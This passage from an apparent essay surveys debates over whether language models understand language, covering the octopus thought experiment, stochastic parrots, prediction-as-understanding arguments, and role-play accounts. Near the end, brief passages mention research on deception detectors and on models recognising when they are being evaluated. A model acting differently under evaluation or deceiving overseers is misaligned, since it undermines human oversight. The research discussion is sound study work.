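Here E is the set of expressions, I is the set of communicative intents, and M is the set of pairs (e, i) where someone can use expression e to convey intent i. Understanding an utterance means working out i from e. Intents are usually about something outside language. For example, someone who says "Open the window!" wants a real window opened.

Bender and Koller also distinguish intent from *standing meaning*, the part of an expression's meaning that stays the same in every context. An exchange in the slides for Bender (2026), *Resisting Dehumanization in the Age of "AI"*, shows how much the two can differ. One person wonders aloud whether to take an umbrella and asks if it is raining, and the other says yes. The first takes this as a recommendation to bring the umbrella, but the other denies having said that. Both know what "yes" means, but they disagree about what saying it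 committed the speaker to.

In the paper's thought experiment, two English speakers, A and B, live alone on separate desert islands and send each other messages through an underwater telegraph cable. A highly intelligent octopus taps the cable. It has never seen the islands and knows no English, but it is very good at finding statistical patterns, and in time it learns to predict B's replies. One day it cuts the cable and answers A in B's place.

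Small talk goes well. Then A invents a coconut catapult, sends instructions for building one and asks how it works on B's island. The octopus doesn't know what "rope" or "coconut" refers to, so it can't build the catapult. It might still pass as B by praising the idea, because B has praised A's ideas before. Finally, a bear attacks A, who has only some sticks and asks for help making a weapon, but the octopus has nothing useful to offer.

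The argument behind the story is that meaning connects expressions with intents about things outside language, and no learner can work out how two sets are connected if it has access to only one of them. The octopus receives only expressions, so it can't learn meaning.

Bender and Koller give a clearer example from programming, in which a model learns from all the well-formed Java code on the web but never sees a program's input or output. They argue that nobody could reasonably expect the model to know what a program does when it runs. They think evidence from children supports the same conclusion. Dutch children who watch German television don't learn German from it, for instance. Children learn a language by interacting with people who attend to the same things as they do.

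The third step is the weakest. A learner with only one of two sets can sometimes work out how they are connected, because the structure of one may carry information about the other. People's sentences depend on what they want and how the world is, so patterns in the sentences partly reflect both. For example, Java code often contains assertions, which are lines stating that two expressions have the same value. A learner might use them to work out what the expressions do.

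In *Provable Limitations of Acquiring Meaning from Ungrounded Form*, Merrill and colleagues (2021) studied mathematically whether a learner can acquire meaning from text alone. If every expression has the same value wherever it appears, a learner can use assertions to work out which expressions are equivalent. If values can change with context, there are some languages for which no algorithm can do this. This seriously limits what text can guarantee, but the result concerns the worst possible languages, which people don't use.

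The story has also held up poorly as a prediction. In an appendix, Bender and Koller gave the plea about the bear to GPT-2, a 2019 language model, and got useless replies. Chatbots now give sensible advice about bears. They were trained on far more than two people's messages, including a lot of text about bears and sticks, so this success alone is weak evidence of understanding. The catapult is a better test because A has only just invented it. Current models can also discuss unfamiliar designs, and often find real faults in them. A defender of the octopus argument can still say that models do this without grasping meaning, but must then give up the claim that a lack of meaning would show in their answers.

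### What "stochastic parrot" meant

In 2021, Bender wrote *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* with Timnit Gebru, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell. Most of the paper is about the harms of ever-larger language models, such as environmental damage, biased training data and misleading text. Google, where Gebru worked, wanted the paper withdrawn or its employees' names removed, and she lost her job in the dispute.

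In a famous passage, "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" describes a language model as "haphazardly stitching together sequences of linguistic forms it has observed", guided by probabilities about how they combine, "but without any reference to meaning: a stochastic parrot". "Haphazardly" is hard to defend, since a model that strung phrases together haphazardly could not keep to the point for a page. The rest of the claim depends on the paper's preceding statement that a language model's text is not grounded in an intent to communicate, a model of the world or a model of the reader's state of mind.

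These claims are not equally plausible. Researchers can test for a model of the world with probes. The paper argues mostly about intent, on the grounds that the training data never included sharing thoughts with a listener. Eryk Salvaggio (2026), in a sympathetic close reading on the site Cybernetic Forests, considers the objection that much of the web consists of people sharing their thoughts with others. Salvaggio answers that the data record what people wrote but not their intent, and compares the model to a dog that goes to church without being Catholic. Salvaggio finds the claim about readers hardest to accept, because companies work so hard to fit a chatbot's replies to an imagined reader.

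*Hunting Undead Stochastic Parrots* attributes much of the confusion to the lack of a clear definition, and judges the critique refuted on some readings and still valid on others. In a March 2026 post, *No, AI is not a stochastic parrot*, Mitchell clarified that the phrase was about language models, not all AI. Bender would also resist applying it to all AI, since she argues in *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) that "AI" doesn't refer to any coherent set of technologies.

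Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, joked in 2022 that he was a stochastic parrot "and so r u". Bender rejects this kind of comparison. She said in WHYY's *Artificial voices sound like us* that people do reuse one another's phrases, but because the phrases mean something to them and they want to communicate. That is a fair description of people, but it doesn't settle whether a system without such motives could still work out what people mean.

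### LeCun's objection

Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for work on neural networks, thinks language models have some understanding, but that it is superficial because they have no experience of the physical world. He thinks people never write down most of what they know about that world. For example, a small child knows roughly what will happen if someone pushes a bottle near the top or near the bottom, and learned it without reading anything.

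In talks in 2025 LeCun supported this with a calculation. A large language model trains on about 10¹⁴ bytes of text, which would take a person hundreds of thousands of years to read. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours. If the optic nerves carry about 2 megabytes a second, the child has received

16,000 × 3,600 × 2,000,000 ≈ 1.2 × 10¹⁴ bytes

through the eyes alone. So a child takes in as much data in four years as the model gets from the world's text.

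Bytes are a poor measure of knowledge, though, because one moment of vision is much like the next, while text is what people thought worth recording. Blind children also learn to talk and reason without visual data. The AI researcher Blaise Agüera y Arcas used the writings of Helen Keller, who was deaf and blind, to argue that concepts don't depend on any one sense. Bender objects in her lecture slides that comparing language models to deafblind people demeans those people and doesn't show that the models have an inner life. Keller could also touch, smell and move around, so her case shows that people can do without sight and hearing, but not that they can do without all experience.

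LeCun's conclusion is about degree, so it is easier to test than Searle's. If he is right, models trained only on text should do noticeably worse on everyday physics than on subjects that people write about in detail, and training on video or through a robot's actions should reduce the gap.

### Models trained on more than text

Many chatbots now learn from images as well as text, and post-training adds human judgements and tasks whose results a computer can check. These additions matter a great deal to the other arguments, but they wouldn't matter to Searle, since the man in the room would just receive more symbols he doesn't understand.

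A photograph of a coconut captioned "coconut" gives a model part of what Harnad wanted, a link between a word and how the thing looks. It also gives the octopus information from outside the cable. Bender and Koller wrote in 2020 that a learner given other data along with form could conceivably learn meaning, to the extent that those data represent what speakers intend. By their account, the original octopus argument does not apply to a model trained on captioned photographs, although such a model may learn little from them about words like "justice".

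Bender has not emphasized this exception. Her slides from February 2026 repeat the octopus argument for "GPT-3 et al", models whose only input was text, and don't discuss whether images would change the conclusion. They focus more on conversation as a joint activity in which people work out one another's intentions, and adding pictures to the training data wouldn't make a chatbot a partner in that activity.

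Human feedback comes closer to teaching meaning. It is as if the octopus could send A many replies and learn each time which one A preferred. A's choices would be evidence of what A wanted, and so of A's intent. Salvaggio accepts that such training ties the model to a person outside it. But a preference carries little information, and raters may prefer an answer that sounds helpful to one that is helpful. In her slides, Bender cites the 260 physicians who annotated 600,000 outputs for ChatGPT Health as an example of hidden human labour, not as a source of meaning.

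Tasks with checkable results weaken the octopus argument most, though only in a limited area. When a model writes a program, runs it and learns from whether it passes the tests, it receives information that Bender and Koller left out of their Java example: what the program does. That information is outside the code, but a computer can supply all of it. The same is true of a calculation or a chess move. Running code can't show a model what a coconut is, and for words like that the model still depends on pictures and on what people have written.

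## The case that predicting text well requires understanding

Bender and Koller argued that their octopus could learn to predict B's messages, but that no amount of prediction could teach it what the messages meant. Some of the people who developed today's language models hold nearly the opposite view, that a network can predict text very well only by working out what the text is about, because text depends so heavily on the world it describes.

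Geoffrey Hinton, who won the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for his work on neural networks, is the best-known defender of this view. In a June 2025 lecture, he argued that language models understand language and don't merely regurgitate it, according to the University of Toronto's *Geoffrey Hinton discusses promise and perils of AI at Toronto Tech Week*. R&D World quotes him as calling it "nonsense" to think that they store text and paste pieces together. He traces these models back to a tiny network he built in 1985, which learned to predict the next word in three-word strings about family relationships. The network came to represent features such as a person's generation, which nobody had given it. In a 2018 lecture quoted in Wright's *I interviewed the 'Godfather of AI' in 1983* (2026), Hinton said that a modern system has "lots of linguistic knowledge, but it wasn't put in by people".

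Hinton's test of understanding was whether a program could explain why a joke is funny. In CEOInterviews' *Geoffrey Hinton on AI understanding*, he says Google's chatbots could do this before OpenAI's.

### The last page of a detective novel

Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI and its chief scientist at the time, gave the most famous version of the argument in March 2023, the day after GPT-4 came out. In the conversation transcribed in *OpenAI Chief Scientist Dr Ilya Sutskever* (2023), he describes a detective novel with a complicated plot and many clues. On the last page, the detective gathers everyone and is about to name the culprit. Sutskever argued that a model has to have followed the plot to predict the next word, and concluded that the better a network predicts text, the more it understands.

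Suppose a detective novel has eight suspects and the next word is the culprit's name. A model that can only narrow the next word to those eight names might give each a probability of 1/8, for a loss of 2.08 on that token. A model that uses the clues to give the right name a probability of 0.9 has a loss of 0.11. Counting phrases can't produce this improvement, because all eight names have appeared many times and none has yet followed the words just before the answer. The novel has to be new, because the training data may include a plot summary of a famous one.

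Sutskever calls text "a projection of the world", and thinks a network trained on enough of it can work out much of what produced it. He says models trained only on text can tell that red is more like orange than like blue. He accepts that models learn this faster from images, but thinks that what is hard to learn from a few billion words becomes easier with trillions. If so, LeCun's point that people leave much of their physical knowledge unwritten shows that models learn it slowly from text, but perhaps not that they can't learn it from text at all.

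A predictor may need to know more than the writer did. AGI Friday's *The Limits of Next-Token Predictors Have Been Greatly Exaggerated* gives the example of medical case notes. A doctor who writes that a patient with a cough then "spikes a fever" only has to record what happened, but a model needs something like a theory of the disease to predict those words reliably across many patients.

Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice-president at Google, came to the view that predicting text well requires understanding while working on the software that suggests the next word on phone keyboards. In *What Is Intelligence?* (Antikythera, 2025), he points out that some predictions are trivial, such as "Humpty …", while others are as hard as any exam question. To complete "In stacked pennies, the height of Mount Kilimanjaro is …", a model needs to know the mountain's height (5,895 metres) and the thickness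 of a US penny (1.52 millimetres), then divide the first by the second to get about 3.9 million. Another of his examples describes a woman called Jen, who has stayed indoors since her dog died, and stops just before saying what her friends decide to do. Knowing what her friends would think she was feeling helps to predict the ending.

Agüera y Arcas hadn't expected larger versions of the keyboard software to do this. In an early 2026 interview with MIT's Poggio Lab, he said that he, like almost everyone else, had assumed some special structure would be necessary. He changed his mind in 2021, when Google's model LaMDA wrote short working functions that weren't in its training data. He now believes that prediction and intelligence are the same thing. This is a much stronger claim than Sutskever's, which is only that good prediction requires understanding.

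### Why memorised text stops helping

The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Training lowers the loss, and the loss falls only when the model gives a higher probability to the tokens that actually come next.
2. Stock phrases and memorised passages bring large gains at first. These gains run out, because most new text differs from all earlier text and the network has limited room.
3. After that, the loss falls further only if the network learns compact methods that also work on new text.
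4. What people write depends on what they are writing about, so the best methods keep track of the people, things and quantities in the text.
5. A network that predicts well enough therefore keeps track of them too, and so understands the text to some extent.

Addition shows how a compact method beats memory. A table of all sums of two numbers from 0 to 999 has 1,000 × 1,000 = 1,000,000 entries. The method children learn at school adds one column at a time, and needs to know only what to write and what to carry for each pair of digits, with or without a 1 carried from the column before. That makes

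10 × 10 × 2 = 200 entries.

To add 478 and 356, for instance, one looks up 8 + 6 (write 4, carry 1), then 7 + 5 with a carry (write 3, carry 1), then 4 + 3 with a carry (write 8), and gets 834.

Suppose the training text contains 100,000 of the million sums, chosen at random. A model that only memorises them has to guess at the other 900,000. But each sum uses three of the school method's 200 entries, so the same text contains an average of 1,500 examples of each entry. A model that learns the method from these examples can do all the sums. For six-digit numbers, the full table of sums grows to a trillion entries, while the school method still needs 200.

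Sutskever describes the same pressure as compression. If a model gives a token the probability P, a computer can store that token in about −log₂ P bits. With the probabilities of 0.25, 0.5 and 0.8 from the example of the cat, "sat on the" takes 2 + 1 + 0.32 ≈ 3.3 bits. Without a model, three tokens from a vocabulary of 100,000 take about 50. But whoever unpacks the text also needs the model, so a fair count is

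total length = length of the model + length of the text given the model.

The million-entry table makes the second term tiny and the first one huge. The school method keeps both small.

Training directly reduces only the second term. The network's fixed size limits the first, but this limit is loose for a large model. A million sums would take up little room among billions of weights, so a model with all the sums in its training data could memorize them without learning to carry. The pressure to learn a method comes mostly from sums the model hasn't seen and from everything else it has to fit into the same weights.

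The addition example also leaves open which method a network learns. It could add from left to right or convert the numbers to binary first, and language models don't add the way children do at school. Using a compact method also doesn't necessarily amount to understanding. A pocket calculator carries correctly, but few people would say it understands numbers. The argument is more convincing for the detective novel, because a good method for predicting its text would have to represent who was where, who wanted what and who lied, and it is hard to say what else following a plot involves.

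An early experiment at OpenAI suggested that prediction can produce such representations. Researchers trained a small network to predict the next character in Amazon reviews, and found that one of its artificial neurons tracked whether the reviewer liked the product. Nobody had labelled the reviews as positive or negative, but the reviewer's opinion helps to predict what comes next.

### "It only predicts the next word"

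Even before post-training, "predicting tokens" is an incomplete description of what a language model does. If a base model is given a French sentence followed by "In English:", it translates the sentence by predicting the next tokens. Many sceptics dismiss the case for understanding on the grounds that a model only predicts tokens. If they infer this from the way developers train the model, they commit what Millière and Buckner call the redescription fallacy.

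Defenders of language models often compare training to evolution. In a debate with LeCun in late 2025, the Google DeepMind physicist Adam Brown argued, by The Decoder's account, that a simple rule such as leaving more offspring or making smaller prediction errors can produce great complexity at a large enough scale. Scott Alexander extends the comparison in Astral Codex Ten's *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species* (2026) by noting that evolution selected human brains for survival and reproduction, but someone doing a maths problem isn't thinking about either.

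Alexander also describes a study by Anthropic researchers of how its model Claude predicts where lines will break in a page of text, a literal case of token prediction. They found that Claude counts the characters in the current line, represents the count as a position on a coiled curve in a six-dimensional space, and rotates such curves to compare the numbers they represent. Describing this process only as predicting the next token is accurate but leaves out the counting.

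The comparison with evolution shows that simple training goals *can* produce complicated abilities, not that they always do, since evolution also produced simple animals such as jellyfish. If sceptics can't rule out understanding based on a model's training goal, defenders can't infer understanding from that goal alone. Millière and Buckner therefore think that studying the training conditions is often not enough, and that researchers have to examine the trained models.

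LeCun doesn't commit the fallacy, although he is a sceptic. In an interview published by the American Academy of Arts & Sciences, he said that the whole idea of training a system through prediction is that it can come to understand "the underlying structure of what it is trained on". Brown and LeCun therefore agree that prediction can teach understanding, and disagree about whether text is enough. When the moderator asked whether language models understand meaning, Brown said yes and LeCun said "sort of", according to the notes in Thoughtful Technologist's *Do LLMs Understand?*

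LeCun objected in the debate that predicting tokens works because a vocabulary is finite, so a model can give every possible next token a probability. A video can continue in endlessly many ways, and he said attempts to predict it pixel by pixel had failed for 20 years. He wants systems that predict an abstract description of what happens next. This seems a reasonable worry about learning physics, but it does little to show that a model can't follow the plot of a novel.

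### From answering questions to having beliefs

The philosophers Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever defend the "Whole Hog Thesis", which holds that ChatGPT is "a full-blown linguistic and cognitive agent", on a par with humans, and can know, believe and desire things (quoted in *Chatbots Output Meaningful (but Problematic) Language*, 2026). Their defence doesn't rely on how chatbots work or how developers train them.

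One argument starts from what any user can observe, such as ChatGPT answering questions, and relies on the ordinary connections between such acts and states of mind. On this argument, if ChatGPT reliably answers "Paris" when asked for the capital of France, it knows that Paris is the capital. Whoever knows something also believes it, so ChatGPT has at least one belief. *Are language models rational?* (2024) calls a similar argument the easiest way to show that language models have beliefs, but then asks whether the models' internal states are really of the right kind.

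Given this argument, sceptics need to explain why they deny that a chatbot knows something when the same evidence would convince them that a stranger does. It isn't enough to say that the chatbot only multiplies matrices, because someone could equally say that a brain only passes signals between cells.

But the argument works only if ChatGPT "answers" questions in the same sense as people do. We also say that a calculator gives the answer or that a phone knows where we are, and few of us conclude that they have beliefs. Cappelen and Dever deny that we speak this loosely about ChatGPT. Murray Shanahan thought we did, at least for the systems of 2022. In *Talking About Large Language Models* (2022), he argued that a bare language model has no idea that its questions come from a person, or that its answer will affect what the person believes. He thought we could at least meaningfully ask whether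 the larger system around a model has beliefs, but his answer for a simple chatbot was still no.

### Block's machine and the limits of memory

Ned Block's imaginary machine, which looks up every reply in stored conversations, is a problem for all these arguments. People had to work out the replies beforehand, so any intelligence in the answers is theirs.

Agüera y Arcas has the most trouble with this example, because he defines a function by what it does and treats two functions as the same if they always give the same outputs. By that standard, Block's machine is as intelligent as the people it imitates. In the Antikythera talk *What Is Intelligence?*, he defends his view by observing that a student who knows maths can pretend not to, but a student who doesn't can't fake a good score. But a student who brought the answers to every possible exam could get a good score without knowing maths,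 and Block's machine works the same way.

Cappelen and Dever can reply that answering questions is only evidence of belief, and that we would stop attributing beliefs to the machine if we opened it and found a list. This reply is sensible, but it means a chatbot's inner workings matter after all.

The lookup-table machine shows that perfect prediction doesn't *logically* require understanding. Hinton and Sutskever therefore need to add that the predictor has limited memory, which is true of real predictors. Schüle's count of possible ten-word sequences shows that a table of even short passages would be too large to store.

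A language model can't store all the text it learns from. A model with 8 billion weights, at two bytes per weight, takes up 16 gigabytes. LeCun estimated that the training text of a large model is 10¹⁴ bytes, about 6,000 times as much. Models do memorise some passages word for word, but Brown pointed out that they had also solved Mathematical Olympiad problems that were not in their training data. AI's later proofs of open problems strengthen his point.

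So language models aren't Block's machine. That doesn't yet mean they understand, because a system could do much more than look up whole conversations and still not keep track of what a text is about.

### Shortcuts that also lower the loss

A model's predictions can improve a lot without the model learning the method we have in mind. In the earlier example of adding two numbers from 0 to 999, a model that treats all 1,999 possible answers as equally likely has a loss of 7.6 per sum. If it learns that the last digit of the answer depends only on the last digits of the two numbers, about 200 possible answers remain, and the loss falls to 5.3. If it also learns to estimate the rough size of the answer from the two hundreds digits, about 20 remain, and the loss falls to 3.0. These two shortcuts remove 60% of the loss, but the model still gets only about one sum in 20 right.

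A model could also use shortcuts to guess the culprit in a detective novel. The culprit is rarely the first suspect and is often someone who seemed harmless early on. A model that had learned these patterns would do better than random guessing without using the clues.

Sutskever could reply that shortcuts run out too. To reduce its loss from 3.0 to nearly 0, a model must use the remaining digits and somehow account for carrying, so eventually only a method that really adds will work. This is right for sums, but a model's loss on ordinary text never gets close to 0, because people's choice of words is partly unpredictable. Nobody can tell from the total how much of the remaining loss comes from this unpredictability and how much from things the model has failed to understand.

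Any one hard prediction also has little effect on the total loss. Naming the culprit correctly lowers the loss by about 2 on a single token, which changes the average over a novel of 100,000 tokens by 0.00002. Following the plot also helps with other predictions in the book, such as who will avoid whom, so the real incentive is larger. But Agüera y Arcas himself notes that easy cases are more common than hard ones, and a model can improve for a long time by getting better at the easy ones.

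So how far a method extends beyond familiar cases matters more than how low the loss is. Sutskever has become more critical of the models on this point. In November 2025 he told the Dwarkesh Podcast that they "generalize dramatically worse than people", and called this "a very fundamental thing". His argument about the detective novel could be right even if training on text tends to produce narrower methods than people learn.

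## The case for a partial or different kind of understanding

Sutskever thinks that predicting text well requires understanding, but also says that models generalise much worse than people. Both could be true if a system understands some things but not others, or understands things differently from people. Several researchers hold views of this kind and think the yes-or-no question is unhelpful.

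### Different kinds for different problems

*The Debate Over Understanding in AI's Large Language Models* (Mitchell and Krakauer, 2022) suggests that AI may have produced new kinds of understanding. (This is Melanie Mitchell, not the Margaret Mitchell who co-wrote the stochastic parrots paper.) Mitchell and Krakauer argue that people understand through concepts, which are compact mental models of things and of what causes what. In astronomy, this kind of understanding led from Ptolemy's circles moving on circles, which predicted the positions of the planets, to Kepler's ellipses, and then to Newton's explanation of the ellipses by gravity. In their view, a language model relies instead on an enormous number of statistical correlations.

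A model can score well on a language test by using correlations between words and right answers, rather than by understanding the text. BERT, an early language model, did nearly as well as people on a test that asks which of two statements fits an argument. Researchers then found that words such as "not" helped to predict the right answer. When they changed the test to remove such patterns, BERT did no better than guessing.

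But a much larger model might have so many correlations that it is nearly always right. Mitchell and Krakauer ask whether those correlations should still be called "shortcuts". They compare such a model to AlphaFold, a Google DeepMind program that predicts protein shapes with superhuman accuracy but doesn't seem to do it the way a biologist would.

They expect each kind of understanding to suit different problems, as species suit different environments. Statistical models should do best where there is a vast record to learn from and only performance matters, and people where data are scarce but the causes are clear. On this view, a model might be better at recognising a rare disease from thousands of case reports, and a mechanic better at working out why a new machine has jammed.

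*Understanding Understanding* (2024) objects that Mitchell and Krakauer neither define understanding nor explain how to evaluate it. The criticism is fair because, without a definition, "a different kind of understanding" could apply to any system that gives good answers, including Block's lookup table.

### Concepts, facts and principles

In *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, Beckmann and Queloz (2025) define understanding something as grasping how its parts connect. They describe three tiers of understanding, based on what a model connects, and look for each one inside trained models.

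The first tier is conceptual understanding. A text may refer to the Golden Gate Bridge by name, as San Francisco's most famous landmark or as "the orange bridge", in any of a hundred languages. A model has the concept if all of these activate a single internal representation, called a feature, and the model uses that feature to produce its answers. Anthropic researchers found such a feature in Claude 3 Sonnet, and when they amplified it strongly, the model answered as though it were the bridge.

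At the second tier, the model connects concepts based on facts about the world, not just on what the concepts mean. Being a mammal is part of what "cat" means, but the model has to learn separately that the Golden Gate Bridge opened in 1937. A model can also keep track of facts that change as a text goes on. The best-known example is a small model that learned Othello from lists of moves and kept an internal record of the board.

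The third tier is a principle that connects many facts, like the school method of addition. One small network learned to add as on a clock face, where 9 + 5 = 2. It first memorised its examples, and much later in training it switched to a general method that treats numbers as angles. Beckmann and Queloz distinguish principles learned in training from those a model works out on the spot for a new kind of problem, and they think models are weaker at the second.

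This definition may be too generous, since a pocket calculator seems to meet it. Beckmann and Queloz could reply that the calculator has none of the concepts and facts that the lower tiers require. But their clearest example of a principle comes from a network that can only add on a circle. The network differs from a calculator mainly in that it found the method itself.

### Many mechanisms at once

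Beckmann and Queloz think that language models can understand, but they call this understanding alien. A person usually follows one method to add 36 and 59, whereas Claude 3.5 ran several at once. One gave an estimate of around 92, and another gave the last digit, 5. Together these give 95, because if the estimate is off by no more than 4, 95 is the only possible sum that ends in 5. The two addition shortcuts in the previous section left about 20 possible answers. More precise versions can leave just one, so a combination of shortcuts is sometimes a method that works.

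The same thing happens with facts. When Claude completes "Michael Jordan plays the sport of", one pathway responds to "plays" and "sport" and makes every sport more likely. A second responds to the name and makes basketball in particular more likely. Beckmann and Queloz compare the result to a huge committee whose members vary widely in expertise and mostly work alone.

Researchers found a mechanism in language models that handles the logical form of a syllogism correctly, whatever its subject. But other mechanisms respond to whether the statements are plausible, and these can override it. A model is therefore less likely to accept a valid argument about apples being institutions than one about apples being fruit.

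People have this bias too, and they use plenty of shortcuts. Beckmann and Queloz reply that people can notice and override a shortcut, and that they try to explain as much as possible with as few principles as possible. They think this is why we can trust someone who understands a subject to be right in cases we haven't checked. With a model, we can't tell even from a long run of right answers whether a sound principle or many shortcuts produced them. But the difference between people and models is probably one of degree. Many people never look for the principle behind what they do, and a reasoning model that checks its own work can sometimes catch a bad first answer.

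### Grammar and thought

Mahowald, Blank and colleagues (2023) distinguish two kinds of language competence in *Dissociating language and thought in large language models*. *Formal* competence is command of a language's rules and patterns. English speakers know, for instance, that "a days" is wrong but "a beautiful five days in New York" is fine. *Functional* competence is the ability to use language in the world, which also requires reasoning, factual knowledge, keeping track of a situation and working out what other people think.

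The distinction comes from brain research. A network of areas, usually on the left side, responds when people read, hear or produce sentences, but not when they do arithmetic, read computer code or think about someone else's state of mind. Some people with global aphasia, who have lost nearly all their language, can still play chess and solve arithmetic problems. People with semantic dementia have roughly the opposite problem. They can still speak, but may no longer know that pumpkins are usually orange, even when shown pictures.

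Mahowald and colleagues use this evidence against two common inferences. One is that a system good at language must be good at thinking, the mistake Russell warned about. The other is that a system bad at thinking must be bad at language. They conclude that the models of the time had nearly human command of English grammar but patchy functional competence. For example, models recognised the pattern "the better the syntax, the better the semantics", but could fail to infer that if the syntax improves, the semantics does too.

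Newer models have overcome many of the failures they listed, such as GPT-3's trouble with adding three-digit numbers. But they had argued only that predicting the next word didn't seem to be enough for functional competence, and that developers would need further training or additional tools to reach it. Developers have since relied heavily on both. Futrell and Mahowald (2026), in *How linguistics learned to stop worrying and love the language models*, still warn that a model may master the form of language without its function, while arguing that linguists have a lot to learn from these models.

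There are two objections to the comparison with the brain. *The Quo Vadis of the Relationship between Language and Large Language Models* (2023) argues that even if adults use separate brain mechanisms for language and thought, the two need not have developed separately. Van Dijk (2025), in *Theory of mind in language, minds, and machines*, points out that a person with aphasia can show thought without words, such as by composing music. Tests of a language model's reasoning, however, present the problem in words, so a wrong answer could come from a weakness in either language or reasoning.

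Researchers can get around the second objection by looking for separate mechanisms inside the model. Mahowald and colleagues suspected that a system would need them to use language as people do, whether developers build them in or they emerge in training. Nobody designed today's models with such a division, and *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?* (2025) calls it an open question whether one has emerged anyway.

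### Shanahan's advice and Dennett's stance

Murray Shanahan is more concerned with how people should talk about these systems. In *Talking About Large Language Models*, he imagines that Alice asks her friend Bob which country is south of Rwanda, then puts the same question to a simple chatbot. Both answer "Burundi". Alice might say that both knew the answer. But Bob could look at a map, ask someone or argue the point, and change his mind if he turned out to be wrong, none of which the chatbot can do.

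Shanahan recommends saying that a language model "encodes" or "contains" knowledge, as an encyclopedia does, and being careful with "believes". In *Still "Talking About Large Language Models"* (2024), he explains that he was writing about when a word is appropriate, not about what belief really is. Some readers had taken him to mean that a system that predicts tokens can never have beliefs, a reading he rejects.

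Shanahan gives the example of a pot that may or may not be full of water. A person can walk over, look inside and report back, and Shanahan thinks the word "belief" originally belongs to situations like this. A simple chatbot is very unlike that person. A system that also takes in images is more similar, one that can search the web or run code is more similar still, and one that controls a robot is the most similar. By this standard, "belief" suits the chatbots of 2026 better than it suited those of 2022, because many can now look things up and correct themselves.

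Shanahan doesn't object to casual talk of what a chatbot thinks, as long as nobody takes it too seriously. The philosopher Daniel Dennett called this way of talking the *intentional stance*, in which people predict what a system will do by treating it as a rational agent with beliefs and desires. For example, it is easier to predict a chess program's moves by assuming it wants to win than by tracing its calculations.

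Dennett went further than Shanahan. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) quotes his claim that any system whose behaviour this strategy predicts well is "in the fullest sense of the word a believer". On this view, no further question remains about whether the beliefs are real. Block's machine would then count as a believer, unless a follower of Dennett adds a condition about what is inside it.

It is also unclear how well the strategy works for language models. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) finds it often helpful, but notes that a change of context easily changes what a model seems to believe, and that models readily treat a description of a situation as an instruction to play a part. If a chatbot tells a user who presents as a doctor that a drug is safe, and tells one who presents as a sceptic of medicine that it is unsafe, saying that the chatbot believes the drug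 is safe does little to predict its answers.

Describing models as having beliefs can also overstate a result. *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025) gives the example of a paper reporting that language models "often know when they are being evaluated". That paper's researchers showed models transcripts and asked whether each came from an evaluation, and the models answered correctly more often than chance. Someone who reads only the title might expect the models to notice an evaluation unprompted and act on it, which is a different ability.

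### The chatbot as an actor

In *Role-Play with Large Language Models*, Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023) offer a way to use words like "believes" about chatbots without taking them literally. They describe a chatbot as playing a character. On this view, the character has beliefs in the way that Hamlet does, though the model itself has none. Hidden text at the start of a conversation introduces a helpful assistant, and the model continues as such a character would.

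The model is more like an improviser than an actor with a script, because it never settles on a single character. Shanahan and colleagues illustrate this with the game of 20 questions. A person thinks of an object and sticks to it, while a chatbot only gives answers that fit its earlier ones. If the player gives up, asks for the object and then regenerates the reply, the chatbot may name a different object that also fits all the answers. They point out that private notes would solve this problem. A reasoning model can now write the object down before the first question.

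Regenerating a chatbot's reply many times also helps to explain its false statements. If it names a different birthplace for an obscure poet each time, it is making them up. If it gives the same wrong town every time, it probably has wrong information stored in its weights, which is the closest it comes to an honest mistake. For example, a model whose training ended before the 2022 World Cup final might say that France are the champions, because a well-informed person would have said so at the time.

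*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* recommends the role-play account as a way to avoid mistaking a chatbot's emotional language for evidence of feelings. But pretending normally requires a pretender, whom *Lessons from a Chimp* describes as taking on other beliefs while keeping them distinct from their own identity. Shanahan and colleagues deny that the model has any such identity and say it is "role-play all the way down", which would make "role-play" itself a metaphor.

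Shanahan and colleagues were writing mainly about base models, and said it was unclear how well their account fits models after further training. Developers now train a chatbot at length to play one character. The more consistently it does so, the less difference there is between playing a character who believes something and believing it. Shanahan and colleagues partly accept this, writing that once a chatbot can send emails, the difference between acting for itself and playing a character who does so starts to look "a little moot".

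### Is the dispute only about a word?

Two people could agree about everything a model does and how it does it, and still disagree about whether to call it understanding. That part of the dispute is about a word, but people draw conclusions from the word. If we say that a colleague who adds 36 and 59 correctly understands addition, we also expect her to be able to add 37 and 59, spot a wrong answer and explain her method. A machine that gets the same sum right may lack one or more of these abilities.

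Van Dijk thinks we attribute understanding to other people, whose minds we can't observe, because doing so lets us predict what they will do without knowing how their brains work. It would be reasonable to do the same for language models wherever the predictions hold up. The claim that models have "a different kind of understanding" is then testable if it specifies which of the usual expectations will fail.

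Fenoglio (2026), in *Asymmetric Communication*, argues that no test of behaviour could settle whether chatbots understand language. When a person asserts something, others can challenge it, ask for reasons and hold the person responsible. A chatbot's users do all of this themselves, however capable the chatbot is, so for Fenoglio it has no standing in the conversation. This is a good argument that people remain responsible for a chatbot's mistakes, but it is less convincing about understanding. A castaway whom nobody can hold to account still understands the letters in his pocket, although Fenoglio could answer that the castaway learned to read among people who did hold him to account.

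### Predictions that a plain yes or no would not make

Views between a simple yes and a simple no make more specific predictions about what chatbots can do. Someone who simply says that chatbots understand would expect each ability to come with the others that accompany it in people, while someone who simply says that they don't would expect them to fail when questions stop resembling the training text.

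| View | What it predicts |
|---|---|
| Mitchell and Krakauer | Models beat people where the record is vast, and lose to them where data are scarce and causes are clear |
| Beckmann and Queloz | Sound methods and shortcuts contribute to the same answer, and researchers can disable some and leave others working |
| Mahowald and colleagues | Grammar and reasoning improve at different stages of training |
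| Shanahan and colleagues | A chatbot's apparent beliefs change with the character that the conversation sets up |

Dennett's view is missing from the table because it yields no prediction of its own, only a conclusion to draw if treating a model as a believer works.

The most direct evidence comes from an experiment by Merullo and colleagues, cited by Beckmann and Queloz, which removed the parts of a model that matter for only a few inputs. The model became much worse at reciting text and at answering factual questions from memory, but it largely kept its ability to reason logically and to answer questions about a text in front of it. If the model only manipulated text, there would be little reason to expect any reasoning to remain once the memorised text was gone.

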